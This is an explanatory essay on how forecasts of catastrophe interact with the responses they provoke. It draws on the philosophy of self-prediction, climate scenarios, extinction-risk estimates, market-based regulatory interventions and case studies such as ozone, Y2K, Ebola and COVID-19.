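Spohn also argues, without appealing to bets, that decision makers compare the results of each option and choose the one they like best, "be its probability as it may". A government would compare acting, which has a cost and leaves a 5% risk, with not acting, which leaves a 30% risk. It would not use the 90% chance that it will act. Levi concedes that people can assign probabilities to their own choices without contradicting themselves, but calls these probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

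Rabinowicz answers that even if the probabilities we assign to our own choices are useless, they need not be harmful. If a government had good evidence yesterday about what it would decide today, it still has that evidence when the meeting starts. He adds that these probabilities may be useful, because people can save effort by spending less time on unattractive options they are unlikely to choose.

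They can also explain why some decisions are unstable. In the puzzle called "Death in Damascus", a man must choose between Aleppo and Damascus, knowing that Death is probably waiting in whichever city he will choose. As he leans towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so Damascus looks safer. The reverse happens as he leans towards Damascus. His probabilities affect his choice in the way that a public forecast affects its audience. Hájek cites a theory by Brian Skyrms that treats all deliberation as a process of this kind. The decision maker raises the probability of any option that looks better than the current mixture of options, recalculates, and continues until the probabilities settle. If the two cities are otherwise alike, the man's probabilities settle at 50%, where neither city looks safer and his forecast of his own choice is self-consistent.

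In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), a reply to Hájek, Vavova agrees that he defeats several arguments for the strong thesis but says he overlooks the most plausible version of the view. That version says people should ignore evidence about what they are likely to decide while they are deciding. James Joyce comes close to agreeing, although he thinks people do have probabilities for their own options. Liu and Price report that he considers it always a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this."

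Banning such evidence completely would go too far. A government that expects its successors to abandon a dam halfway has a good reason not to start it. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that people may use predictions about themselves, but that what they would do if they were fully rational and strong-willed also matters in its own right. Someone who foresees giving in to temptation can plan around it, but having foreseen it doesn't fully excuse giving in.

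Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words. An airport arrivals board may still hold a record of the old arrival time while its flaps are turning, but travellers should wait for the new one. Similarly, a person who is deciding may remember an earlier probability of choosing A, and philosophers can argue about whether to still call it a belief. Liu and Price also see a deeper reason for the gap. For someone who has to take responsibility for a decision, the question "What am I going to do?" becomes "What should I do?", and evidence about past habits does not answer it.

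The strong thesis therefore seems to go too far as a rule about what people can coherently believe. The part that still holds is that the chance that I will choose an option is not in itself a reason for me to choose it.

### From one person to a government

If the strong thesis were true, it would apply to catastrophes as well as actions. Rabinowicz points out that people who have a probability for an event, and who know how it depends on their own action, can work out the probability that they will act. For the flood, the formula is

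P(action) = [P(flood) − P(flood without action)] ÷ [P(flood with action) − P(flood without action)]

which gives (7.5 − 30) ÷ (5 − 30) = 0.9. A government that accepts all three figures thereby accepts a 90% forecast of its own decision. If Levi and Spohn are right, it should not have an overall probability of the flood while it is still deciding. It can have only the two conditional probabilities, which tell it that the overall risk is somewhere between 5% and 30%.

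The width of the range is the amount of risk a person controls, so the range is narrower for people with less control. Suppose a minister's vote would raise the chance of action from 40% to 80%. The risk is then 20% if the minister votes against it and 10% if they vote for it. For a citizen whose letter would raise the chance from 90% to 91%, the range is only 7.25% to 7.5%, and treating it as a single number makes almost no difference.

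Nielsen's complaint is therefore fairer to some people than to others. A board that could halt a dangerous project misleads itself if it reports one figure for the outcome. A junior engineer at the same company may be closer to the citizen than to the minister, and that engineer's probability of doom is mostly a forecast of what other people will do.

Governments also differ from individuals in that one part can study another. A forecasting office can estimate how the cabinet will vote while the cabinet is still debating. Liu and Price discuss a similar case in which a phone's digital assistant predicts its owner's choice at breakfast. They do not count the assistant as part of the person who chooses, because it shares no responsibility for the choice. By the same reasoning, the office can have a probability for the decision even if the cabinet should not use one. Hájek finds the strong thesis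 especially implausible for groups. Some of its defenders say that people cannot see themselves from the inside and the outside at once, but a group has no inner experience that would stop it from seeing itself from the outside.

Humanity is less organised than a cabinet. The choices that Nielsen says "we" can make belong to many governments, companies and individuals, and each of them has to predict what the others will do. Any one of them can sensibly have an overall probability of catastrophe that mostly reflects those predictions. Unless humanity decides as a single body, there is always someone outside a given choice who can forecast it.

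### Should emissions scenarios have probabilities?

Climate scientists faced the same problem. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a set of scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions but declined to call any of them the most likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, arguing that to combat global warming, people must first assess how likely it is. He feared that if the experts who wrote the scenarios gave no probabilities, less qualified readers would supply their own.

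Climate modellers soon did something similar. A 2001 study treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely to obtain a probability distribution for future warming. Equal weights make the forecast depend on how many scenarios of each type were written, so they aren't neutral. If 7 of the 35 have very high emissions, the probability of such a future is 20%. Writing five more scenarios of that type would raise it to 12 out of 40, or 30%, without any change in the world.

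Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, answered Schneider in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (2001). They argued that probability in the natural sciences rests on repeated experiments and measured frequencies, and that scenarios about society, technology and policy are radically different. They also worried that experts' opinions would give a false impression of knowledge.

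The argument from frequencies would also rule out probabilities for how the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The Earth has only one climate, so nobody can observe how often a doubling of carbon dioxide warms it by more than 4°C, but scientists assign probabilities to that using physics, past climates and judgement. Emissions are different mainly because people choose them, partly in response to what they read about the climate, and nobody knows how the world's governments will respond over a century. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, call this kind of response reflexive human behaviour and judge it "largely intractable" for prediction.

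Dessai and Hulme thought it was still unresolved whether probabilities are useful, and that the answer depended on such things as the purpose and timescale of the analysis. The philosophers' dispute helps explain why purpose matters. A mayor planning a sea wall has almost no influence on global emissions and, for the same reason as the insurer, needs to know how likely a high-emissions future is. Negotiators at a climate summit are choosing the emissions, so for them a 20% probability of the high path is a forecast of their own agreement. The IPCC writes for both groups, so the same scenario is an uncertain fact for some of its readers and an option for others.

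In slides from 2023, the IPCC still holds that the likelihood of an individual scenario "cannot be defined", and it distinguishes uncertainty about the science from uncertainty about which scenario will occur. It also warns that deep uncertainty about scenarios does not make them unlikely. It recommends considering the full range, including high emissions combined with a climate that is very sensitive to them.

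That still allows probabilities within each scenario. Schneider and Mastrandrea (2005), in *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways*, start from the fact that policy decisions will strongly influence whether the world avoids dangerous interference with the climate, and link the probability of danger to the path of emissions. Dessai and Hulme also saw considerable scope for combining conditional probabilities with scenarios. Such probabilities give the negotiators what they need, but the mayor still has to decide how much weight to give each scenario.

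The mayor doesn't always need a probability. Smith and Stern (2011) argue that people can act rationally even when they cannot get probabilities from climate science. The town should build a wall if it would be worth its cost in every scenario. But if the wall would be worth its cost only on the highest path, the decision depends on how likely that path is, and the mayor will be judging that likelihood even if nobody writes down a number.

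### What published estimates assume

Estimates of extinction risk rarely come with a list of scenarios, so readers have to find out what response the forecaster expected. Toby Ord is unusually clear about this. In *The Precipice* (2020), he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential, at one in six within the next hundred years. His estimate allows for people making substantial efforts as the dangers grow. It would have been substantially higher if he had assumed "business as usual", with concern and spending at their present levels. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects humanity to remove before pulling the trigger.

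One in six is therefore an all-things-considered forecast, and the two bullets suggest a risk of about one in three under business as usual. A campaigner who quotes one in six as the danger if the world carries on as it is gives about half of Ord's figure for that case. The one-in-three figure still assumes that people keep doing what they already do to prevent catastrophes, so it isn't the risk if nothing is done.

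The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Its participants included specialists in particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions. The median specialist gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of 6%, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The question defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, but it did not specify what governments would do about the dangers, so participants had to make their own assumptions about that.

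We can't tell from the medians alone whether the groups disagreed about the dangers or about how the world would respond. Suppose everyone put the risk at 0.5% with a strong worldwide response and 10% without one. Someone about 95% confident of a strong response would then put the overall risk at 1%, and someone about 42% confident would put it at 6%. Nothing suggests that this explains the whole gap, but the published totals are consistent with it.

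*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that this explains at least some of the disagreement about AI. People who expect companies to invest heavily in safety, or governments to regulate strictly, will give lower figures than people who don't. The essay does not measure how much of the disagreement comes from these differing expectations. It uses Stefan Schubert's term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how much societies will adapt. A reader of the essay commented that many forecasts with no stated conditions are best understood as describing the "default trajectory", which is close to Ord's business as usual.

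The effect can be large even when people agree completely about the danger. The two analysts in this invented example accept the same three conditional probabilities:

| Response | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of this response, first analyst | Chance of this response, second analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| Partial | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| Full | 2% | 60% | 10% |
| **Overall risk** | | **9.7%** | **28.7%** |

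Both analysts would tell a government that a full response cuts the risk from 40% to 2%, so they agree about what it should do, even though a newspaper would call the first an optimist and the second a pessimist. They disagree only about politics, so further research on the danger itself might change both totals but would not remove the gap between them.

Two forecasters can also agree on the overall risk but disagree about whether action would change it. Suppose one thinks the risk is 10% whatever anyone does. The other thinks it is 50% if the government does nothing and zero if it acts, and that the government is 80% likely to act. Both would report an overall risk of 10%, so a survey that asked only for that number would miss their disagreement.

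## What can a decision maker learn from a forecast that already assumes a response?

A forecast that assumes a government will respond to a risk can mislead the government into not responding. Suppose experts say a dam has a 5% chance of failing. The dam may be sound, or it may be weak, with a 30% chance of failing that repairs would cut to 5%, and the experts are certain the government will make them. Repairs are expensive, so the government wants to make them only if the dam is weak. If the dam is weak but the government cancels the repairs because the 5% forecast is reassuring, the risk rises to 30%.

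Economists call this the circularity problem and have studied it mostly in financial markets. A share price is an all-things-considered forecast, because investors pay what they expect the firm to be worth after managers, regulators and everyone else have acted. Officials also watch prices for signs of trouble. *Mr. Bernanke*, a post on the blog TheMoneyIllusion, describes how this can mislead the US Federal Reserve. Markets rise because investors expect the Fed to help the economy, and the Fed then decides that no help is needed because markets have risen.

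### Inflation forecasts

The problem appeared in monetary policy when economists proposed that central banks set policy using private forecasts of inflation. Suppose a bank's target is 2%, and forecasters expect a shock that would push inflation to 5% if the bank did nothing. If they trust the bank to offset the shock, they forecast 2%. The bank sees that the forecast is on target and does nothing, so inflation reaches 5%. If they forecast 5% instead, the bank acts and inflation stays at 2%.

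In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) showed that strict targeting of private forecasts is typically incompatible with a rational expectations equilibrium, in which people's expectations are right on average given what they know. They added that policies close to strict targeting are also likely to work badly. They concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but a central bank ultimately needs its own explicit model of the economy.

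According to Woolsey (2011) in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, Bernanke and Woodford thought a central bank could still put private forecasts of the shocks into its own model. The bank's policy does not change the shock, so forecasting the shock doesn't require guessing what the bank will do. A government worried about a dam could similarly ask engineers how deep the cracks are. Woolsey objects that Bernanke and Woodford assume every forecaster has the same true model and accurate information, whereas real forecasters disagree and a bank should combine their views with its own. That is sensible advice, but disagreement among forecasters doesn't remove the circularity. If they all expect the bank to keep inflation near 2%, their average inflation forecast will be near 2% however large the shock is.

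### Two firms with the same price

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) works out when a decision maker can still learn from such a forecast. In one example, a board of directors is deciding whether to replace the chief executive. A middling share price may mean the executive is bad and investors expect the board to act, or that the executive is not bad enough to replace.

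In their model, a firm has a fundamental value θ, its expected earnings if nobody intervenes. Traders know θ, but the regulator does not. Intervention adds T to the firm's value but costs the regulator something, so the regulator wants to intervene only if θ is below some cutoff. The regulator sees the market price and has a private estimate of θ, which may be wrong by up to κ in either direction.

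An equilibrium must meet two conditions. The regulator must intervene whenever the expected benefit, judged from the price and the private estimate together, exceeds the cost, and must not intervene when it falls short. The price must also equal the firm's expected value, including any intervention. If the price moves one for one with the firm's value, this means

P(θ) = θ + T × (probability that the regulator intervenes at θ)

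Suppose that a rescue adds 30 to a firm's value and that the regulator wants to rescue every firm worth less than 50. If traders expect the regulator to rescue all of those firms and only those firms, a weak firm worth 40 without a rescue trades at 70, the same price as a healthy firm worth 70. Any price between 50 and 80 could belong to either a firm that needs a rescue or a firm worth 30 more that does not.

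A regulator who knows only the price must treat two firms with the same price alike. Rescuing both would make the healthy firm worth 100, and rescuing neither would leave the weak one worth 40. If the regulator tossed a coin, they would be worth 85 and 55 on average. Their values differ in every case, so informed traders would not give them the same price. But if every firm had a different price, the regulator could work out each firm's value and would rescue only those worth less than 50, which would bring both prices back to 70. The model therefore has no equilibrium. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers refuse to quote prices for some firms because they would lose money.

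A private estimate can solve the problem even if it is too rough to use alone. Suppose the regulator's estimate is never wrong by more than 10. If the estimate is 48, the firm is worth between 38 and 58, a range that includes firms on both sides of the cutoff. But if the price is 70, the firm can only be worth 40 or 70, so it must be worth 40. This works whenever the maximum error, κ, is less than half the difference in value, T, between firms with the same price. Here T is 30, so the error must be below 15.

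If the maximum error is only slightly below that limit, the regulator may still make mistakes. If traders expect occasional rescues of firms worth a little more than 50, the prices of those firms rise until they match the prices of weak firms less than 30 below them. The regulator can no longer always tell the two apart and so rescues some healthy firms, as the traders expected. Whether such mistakes can persist depends on whether the price rises faster or slower as the firm's value increases. Shares gain value faster as a firm moves away from bankruptcy, so relying on their prices can lead to too much intervention, while debt stops gaining value once lenders are sure of repayment, so relying on its price can lead to too little.

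In the numerical example, no equilibrium exists if the regulator's error can exceed 15. The traders already know every firm's value perfectly, so better forecasting would not help, but a more effective intervention would, because firms with the same price would then differ more in value. If a rescue added 60, the regulator could tolerate errors of almost 30.

The difficulty arises only when the response improves the outcome. If the regulator closed firms worth less than 50 and this cost shareholders 30, the weak firm would trade at 10 and the healthy one at 70, so the regulator would need no private estimate. Similarly, if governments respond to the threat of war by arming, and arming makes war more likely, their expected response raises the forecast risk for the most dangerous disputes, so those disputes cannot be mistaken for safe ones.

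### What the regulator can do

Bond and colleagues conclude that a regulator needs good information of its own to use the market's. Bond and Goldstein (2011), in *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices*, give another reason for this. In their model, each trader knows only a little about a firm and dislikes risk. When the government uses its own information to support weak firms, it reduces the traders' risk, so they trade more and the price reflects more of what they know. If the government relies on the price instead, they trade less and the price becomes less informative. For moderate interventions, the government does best if it can commit in advance to giving the price less weight than will seem right once it sees the price. An official who is overconfident about the government's own information would do this without a commitment.

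Watching the prices of several securities helps a regulator whose own estimate is already fairly good. Relying on share prices can lead only to too much intervention, and relying on debt prices only to too little, so a regulator who watches both avoids both mistakes. But Bond and colleagues find that the second price doesn't help if the regulator's own estimate is too poor. Bond and Goldstein find that additional securities can even reduce the total information in prices.

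The regulator could also publish its estimate before trading begins. This eliminates the mistaken equilibria because traders then know what the regulator believes, but it again does not help a regulator whose estimate is poor. Banks might also give supervisors less access if they expected the supervisors to publish their findings. According to Bond and Goldstein, the effect on trading depends on what the government discloses. Traders trade less when it publishes what it knows about firms, because they lose part of their advantage, and more when it publishes its policy goals, because they face less uncertainty.

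The only remedy that works however little the regulator knows is a separate market on the intervention itself. Traders buy and sell a ticket that pays $1 if the regulator intervenes. The ticket costs about $1 when the firm is worth 40 and almost nothing when it is worth 70, so the regulator can subtract the expected rescue from the share price:

θ = P − 30 × (ticket price in dollars)

The market requires an action that the public can observe and verify, and traders who are willing to reveal what they know. Siemroth (2021), in *When can decision makers learn from financial market prices?*, argues that traders in some companies' internal prediction markets lose by revealing it. For example, an employee who knows that a project is running late might buy a contract that pays if the project misses its deadline. If the manager notices the price and assigns more staff, and the project then finishes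 on time, the employee loses the bet.

A regulator might instead commit in advance to a rule based on the price. In the model, this guarantees an equilibrium, but the regulator makes the wrong decision for a set of firm values at least 30 wide.

### Laboratory and market evidence

Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013), in *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*, tested the model on 424 students. In each round, ten traders exchanged an asset worth between $2 and $8, and three regulators saw the median price but not the asset's value. The regulators earned money for intervening when the value was below $5 and for not intervening otherwise. Intervention raised the asset's value by $2 in some sessions and lowered it by $2 in others.

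Without interventions, prices were typically within about 20 cents of the true value. When intervention added $2 and the asset was worth just under $5, the average pricing error was $1.30 larger. Regulators made the wrong decision in 34% of cases just below the cutoff and 50% just above it. But when intervention removed $2, they were also wrong in 45% of cases just above the cutoff, where the theory predicts no difficulty. Regulators in those sessions often seem to have compared the price with $5 without allowing for what traders expected. Some of the errors therefore came from misreading informative prices.

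Adding a market on the intervention made prices more accurate and confined errors to a narrower range of values, but it did little to reduce the number of errors. Although this remedy is perfect in theory, it helped only a little, at least with students who had ten rounds to learn it.

A second experiment, by Davis and Prescott (2017), also found problems with giving regulators independent information. Each regulator had a 50% chance of learning the asset's true value. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018) reports that traders tended to assume the regulators always knew it, which led to frequent errors when the regulators did not. When intervention added value, these errors outweighed the benefit of the extra information, and a mechanical rule that intervened whenever the price fell below a threshold did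 better. Private information may therefore do harm if forecasters overestimate how much the authorities know.

Real markets show signs of the same effect. Bond and colleagues cite a finding by DeYoung and others that the debt of weaker banks rises in price after an unexpectedly poor examination rating, presumably because investors expect supervisors to step in. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang studied takeovers in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (2012). A low share price attracts buyers, but the expectation of a buyer raises the price, and earlier studies had found only a weak relation between share prices and takeovers. Edmans and colleagues isolated price changes linked to investors withdrawing money from mutual funds. A fall from the upper to the lower quartile of valuations raised the chance of a takeover by seven percentage points, compared with an average chance of 6%. The expectation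 of a takeover had obscured most of this relation in earlier studies, though the result doesn't show how often it misled buyers.

### Epidemics, wars and extinction

In their survey *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2011) distinguish between how well a price predicts a firm's value and how well it reveals the information decision makers need. The distinction also applies to forecasts of catastrophe. If everyone rightly expects a health ministry to stop an epidemic, a forecast of very few deaths is accurate, but the ministry cannot learn from it how many people would die if it did nothing.

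A government can ask an epidemiologist for a forecast conditional on a particular response, an advantage over bank regulators, who get only one market price for a bank's shares. A government that has only an overall forecast needs another way to interpret it.

Independent information is easiest to get in an epidemic, because a ministry can count infections and track their growth. Before a war, a government can watch troop movements, although the other side will try to hide its intentions. In the model, if action lowers a risk by 25 percentage points, two dangers with the same overall forecast can be 25 points apart, so the government's own estimate must be within 12.5 points of the truth to tell them apart. That is a modest requirement for a familiar disease, but for human extinction a government has few measurements and would largely rely on the same arguments as the forecasters.

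Disclosing planned responses also suits epidemics. If a ministry announces the infection rate at which it will close schools, forecasters and their readers will both know what response to assume. But a government that fears an attack may not want to publish its plans, because the enemy will read them.

A forecast of the response can be useful even without a market. For the dam, suppose the experts put the overall risk at 7.5%, the chance of repairs at 90% and the risk after repairs at 5%. The government can then calculate the risk without repairs:

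(7.5% − 0.9 × 5%) ÷ 0.1 = 30%

This calculation becomes less reliable as the response becomes more certain. If repairs are 99% likely, the overall risk is 5.25%. If experts round that to 5.3%, the government will calculate a 35% risk without repairs, but if they round it to 5%, the government will calculate 5%, as if the dam were sound. If repairs are certain, the overall risk is 5% however weak the dam is. Bond and colleagues' regulator avoids this problem because it knows exactly how much a rescue adds, but a government facing an unfamiliar danger usually doesn't know how much its response would help. The more confident forecasters are that the authorities will act, the less the authorities can learn from the forecast about what would happen if they did nothing.

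Extinction poses a further difficulty because the response would consist of many decisions by governments and companies over decades. Forecasters can estimate how likely a parliament is to pass a particular law, but no one could verify that "humanity responds adequately" in time to settle a bet.

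## If no disaster follows a warning, was the warning wrong?

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, people often conclude that the forecaster exaggerated the danger. They may be right, but people may also have acted on the warning and prevented the disaster, or something unrelated to the warning may have removed the danger. It may also have been luck, since a disaster with a 30% chance of happening doesn't happen 70% of the time.

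The outcome alone says little about which explanation is correct. Suppose a town thinks its dam is equally likely to be weak or sound. A weak dam has a 30% chance of failing, or 5% if the town repairs it, while a sound dam has a 1% chance either way. The town makes the repairs and the dam holds. The probability that it was weak is now

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 49%

which is almost the same as before. If the dam had held without repairs, the probability would have fallen to 41%. The better the repairs work, the less the town learns from the dam's survival about whether it needed them.

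### Evidence that can separate the explanations

Scientists can simulate a world in which nobody acted and compare it with the real one. But the simulation usually relies on the theory behind the warning, so it adds little evidence about whether the warning was right unless they have tested that theory in some other way.

Researchers can also compare places that acted on a warning with places that did not. If both escaped harm, the danger was probably overstated. But the places that ignored the warning may have been in less danger to begin with, or may have benefited from what others did.

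A third kind of evidence is the forecaster's record before anyone reacted. Buck's definition of a reflexive prediction depends on whether the prediction would have turned out differently if it had stayed private. Harel objects that scientists cannot observe or measure what would have happened, and proposes comparing a theory's predictions over time instead. Under this test, a theory defeats itself if it correctly predicted some quantity in an earlier period but failed to in a later one because people believed the later prediction and their reaction was enough to falsify it. If an economist's wheat forecasts were right for years while only colleagues saw them, and went wrong as soon as growers read them, the growers' reaction is a likely cause. If the forecasts were always wrong, the theory is probably just bad.

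Buck had rejected comparisons over time because one prediction of one event cannot be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. Harel answers that a general theory yields many predictions, one for each period. This makes his test more practical than Buck's, but it still depends on a counterfactual. To show that the growers' reaction falsified the forecast, the economist must argue that the price would otherwise have fallen, and the theory's good record is only one reason to think so. An unrelated change in the same year, such as a drought, could also have kept the price from falling. Theories of catastrophe, moreover, seldom have a record of predicting catastrophes.

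Most forecasts of catastrophe combine several quantities, and people's response to the warning changes only some of them. A lockdown changes how many people catch a virus but has much less effect on the share of infected people who die. Researchers can therefore check the forecast of that share even after a government has acted.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later tightened the limits. The ozone layer thinned but did not collapse, and according to a 2022 United Nations assessment, it is expected to return to its 1980 state over most of the world by about 2040.

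In *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman and colleagues simulated the atmosphere's chemistry and circulation with ozone-destroying gases growing by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Summer levels of skin-burning ultraviolet light more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

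Measurements from the atmosphere support the chemistry in this simulation. In 1987 scientists flew instruments into the ozone hole over Antarctica and found that ozone fell sharply where a reactive form of chlorine rose. The theory was right about the cause, but it had earlier badly underestimated the damage near the pole. Between 1979 and 1984, reports from the US National Academy of Sciences cut the expected long-term loss of ozone from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. In 1985 British scientists announced the Antarctic hole, which nobody had predicted.

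The simulation's weakest assumption is that manufacturers would have gone on expanding production for decades while sunburn and crop damage became steadily worse. Some later government would surely have intervened, so the 67% loss describes the risk if nothing is done and is a poor guide to what would have happened if the 1987 negotiations had failed. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) avoided much of this problem by asking what the Protocol had already achieved. In their simulation without the Protocol, the Antarctic hole was 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole opened over the Arctic in 2011.

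Concentrations of the ozone-depleting gases levelled off and began to fall after factories stopped making them, as the chemistry implied they would, and no unrelated change explains this. Of these cases, ozone is therefore the clearest example of a warning that led people to prevent the harm.

### The year-2000 computer problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 these programs would treat the year as 1900. Some commentators predicted failures of power grids, banks and air traffic control. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs start at around $300 billion, including about $100 billion in the United States. The date passed with few serious failures.

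For Y2K, researchers can compare countries that prepared to very different degrees. In *The Y2K Scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) pointed out that countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less than the United States, Britain and Australia, yet had few problems. Many small firms and schools in the countries that spent heavily had also done little and had few problems. If most unrepaired systems had been about to fail, all these places should have suffered badly. Quiggin concluded that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke.

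The comparison has two weaknesses. Countries that spent little often relied less on computers, so they had less to repair. They also benefited from other countries' spending, because a software company that corrected a product for American customers usually sold the corrected version everywhere. Italy's low spending shows that it did not need an American-sized budget of its own, but not that the world could have done without one.

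The Y2K bug was a real danger to some systems. A date error in a Sheffield hospital's computer gave about 150 pregnant women wrong results from Down's syndrome screening. The prediction of wider failures had an early test in April 1999, when the governments of Japan, Canada and New York State began accounting years that ran into 2000. Their financial systems kept working, but programmers had already repaired many of them, so the test didn't show how unrepaired systems would have fared. The evidence suggests that programmers prevented many costly faults, and that forecasts of a general breakdown were wrong.

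### Ebola in West Africa

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published projections of the Ebola epidemic in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Martin Meltzer and colleagues estimated that the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 without further intervention or changes in behaviour. They believed that official counts missed more than half of all cases, so they multiplied by 2.5 to correct for this and got 1.4 million. By late January the two countries had reported fewer than 20,000 cases.

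Newspapers gave most attention to the 1.4 million figure, but the CDC had also projected that the epidemic would be nearly over by the same date if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings where they were unlikely to infect anyone. The second projection was close to what happened in Liberia, where new cases had become rare by January.

The high figure depended on cases growing at the same rate for 16 weeks. Cases had to double roughly every 18 days to go from about 8,000 reported at the end of September to 550,000 in January. If they had doubled every 30 days, the total would have been about 106,000. Few epidemics grow steadily for so long, because people who see their neighbours dying change what they do.

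The timing makes it hard to credit the projection with Liberia's escape. New cases there were already levelling off around the time of publication, as communities isolated the sick and adopted safer burials. A week before publication, President Obama had announced a military mission to build treatment units. The *New York Times* later reported that the 11 units the mission built in Liberia treated only 28 Ebola patients in total, because most opened after the epidemic had waned. In Sierra Leone, cases kept rising until late in the year, so help that arrived after September had more chance of making a difference. People's actions seem to have stopped the epidemic, but most of those who acted in Liberia were responding to Ebola itself and would never have seen the CDC's figures.

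### Imperial College's scenarios for COVID-19

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published its projections for the coronavirus epidemic. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Report 9*, simulated the people of Great Britain at home, at school, at work and in the wider community, and varied the measures the government might take. Critics later accused the team of predicting half a million deaths that never came. That figure belonged to only one of several scenarios:

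| Scenario for Great Britain | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 410,000 to 550,000 (main estimate 510,000) |
| Mitigation: isolation of cases, household quarantine and distancing for people over 70, for about three months | about 250,000 |
| Suppression: isolation, quarantine and distancing for everyone, over two years | 44,000 to 120,000 |
| Suppression with school and university closures as well, over two years | 5,600 to 48,000 |

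The ranges reflect how fast the virus might spread and, for suppression, how soon the government would respond to a rise in cases. According to ITV News' *UK’s full Covid-19 death toll passes 'damning milestone' of 200,000* (2022), the United Kingdom recorded 94,998 deaths involving COVID-19 in 2020 and 82,200 in 2021. The two-year total of about 177,000 is a third of the main estimate for an epidemic with no response, but higher than the estimate in every suppression scenario.

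None of the scenarios matches what the country did. In the suppression scenarios, distancing was in force for more than half of the two years and returned whenever intensive care cases passed a threshold. England lifted most restrictions in July 2020 and was slow to restore them in the autumn. The scenarios also left out the more transmissible variants that later raised the death toll and the vaccines that lowered it. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) points out that the team had not specifically modelled the lockdown that began on 23 March.

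Rice and colleagues reran the model with a similar set of measures. It matched deaths in the first wave if each infected person initially infected about 3 to 3.5 others. The Imperial team had considered only values from 2.0 to 2.6, so their report underestimated how easily the virus spread. The rerun is weaker evidence than a successful forecast because Rice and colleagues chose the value after seeing the deaths, and they acknowledge that other adjustments could also have fitted the data.

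### The fatality rate

The share of infected people who die is a better test of whether the Imperial team overstated the danger, because researchers could measure it whatever the government did. The team put it at 0.9% for Britain (range 0.4% to 1.4%). Neil Ferguson, who led the team, explains how it reached an estimate in February 2020 in a witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). About 18% of people with known infections in China were dying, but nobody knew how many mild cases the authorities had missed. Twelve flights had taken foreigners home from Wuhan, and doctors had tested everyone on board. The results implied that the city was detecting only one infection in 19, and 18% divided by 19 is about 0.9%. The team then refined the estimate with more data and adjusted it for the ages of the British population.

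Later studies of Britain's first wave used blood tests to estimate how many people had been infected. They gave fatality rates from 0.9%, in a study that left out deaths in care homes, to about 1.6%. Ferguson has an interest in this comparison, and his team did one of the studies, but other groups reached similar figures. The virus was at least as deadly as Ferguson's team had said. If the rate had been 0.1%, an epidemic without any response would have killed only about 50,000 people.

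Harel's test is harder to apply here because the model had no track record with this virus. Critics pointed to Ferguson's earlier work on other diseases. In 2002 he and his colleagues estimated that between 50 and 50,000 people in Britain would eventually die of the human form of mad cow disease caught from beef. Fewer than 200 have died, which is within the range. But almost any death toll would have fallen within a range that wide, so the result is little evidence for or against his skill as a forecaster.

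### How much did people change before governments ordered it?

The 510,000 figure also depended on 81% of the population catching the virus while everyone carried on as normal. Ferguson and colleagues called this unlikely and expected people to change their behaviour even without orders. Mobile phone records show that people did, at least in the United States.

In *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19*, Yang, Gaulin and colleagues (2025) compared movement in each state with the same days in 2019. On average, movement was above normal 20 days before a state's lockdown, then fell to a low of about 60% of normal. Much of the fall came before the lockdown began. *Mobile device location data reveal human mobility response to state-level stay-at-home orders* reports that the share of Washington DC residents staying at home rose from 27% to 54% in two weeks, before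 the city issued its order.

In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) tried to separate the effect of fear on customer traffic from the effect of legal orders. They used phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million businesses to compare places in the same commuting area that had different rules because a state or county border ran between them. Customer traffic fell by 60 percentage points overall, and they attribute only 7 of those points to legal restrictions. The comparison probably misses some of the orders' effect, because people who hear that the next county has closed its shops may take the danger more seriously and stay at home too.

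Orders seem to have mattered more in Europe. *Early social distancing policies in Europe, changes in mobility* links mandatory stay-at-home orders in 27 countries with 16.7% less movement and voluntary ones with 8.4% less. Yang and colleagues also found that lockdowns and reported cases and deaths both mattered. Together they accounted for about 71% of the variation in movement within a typical American state, while reported cases and deaths alone accounted for only 46%.

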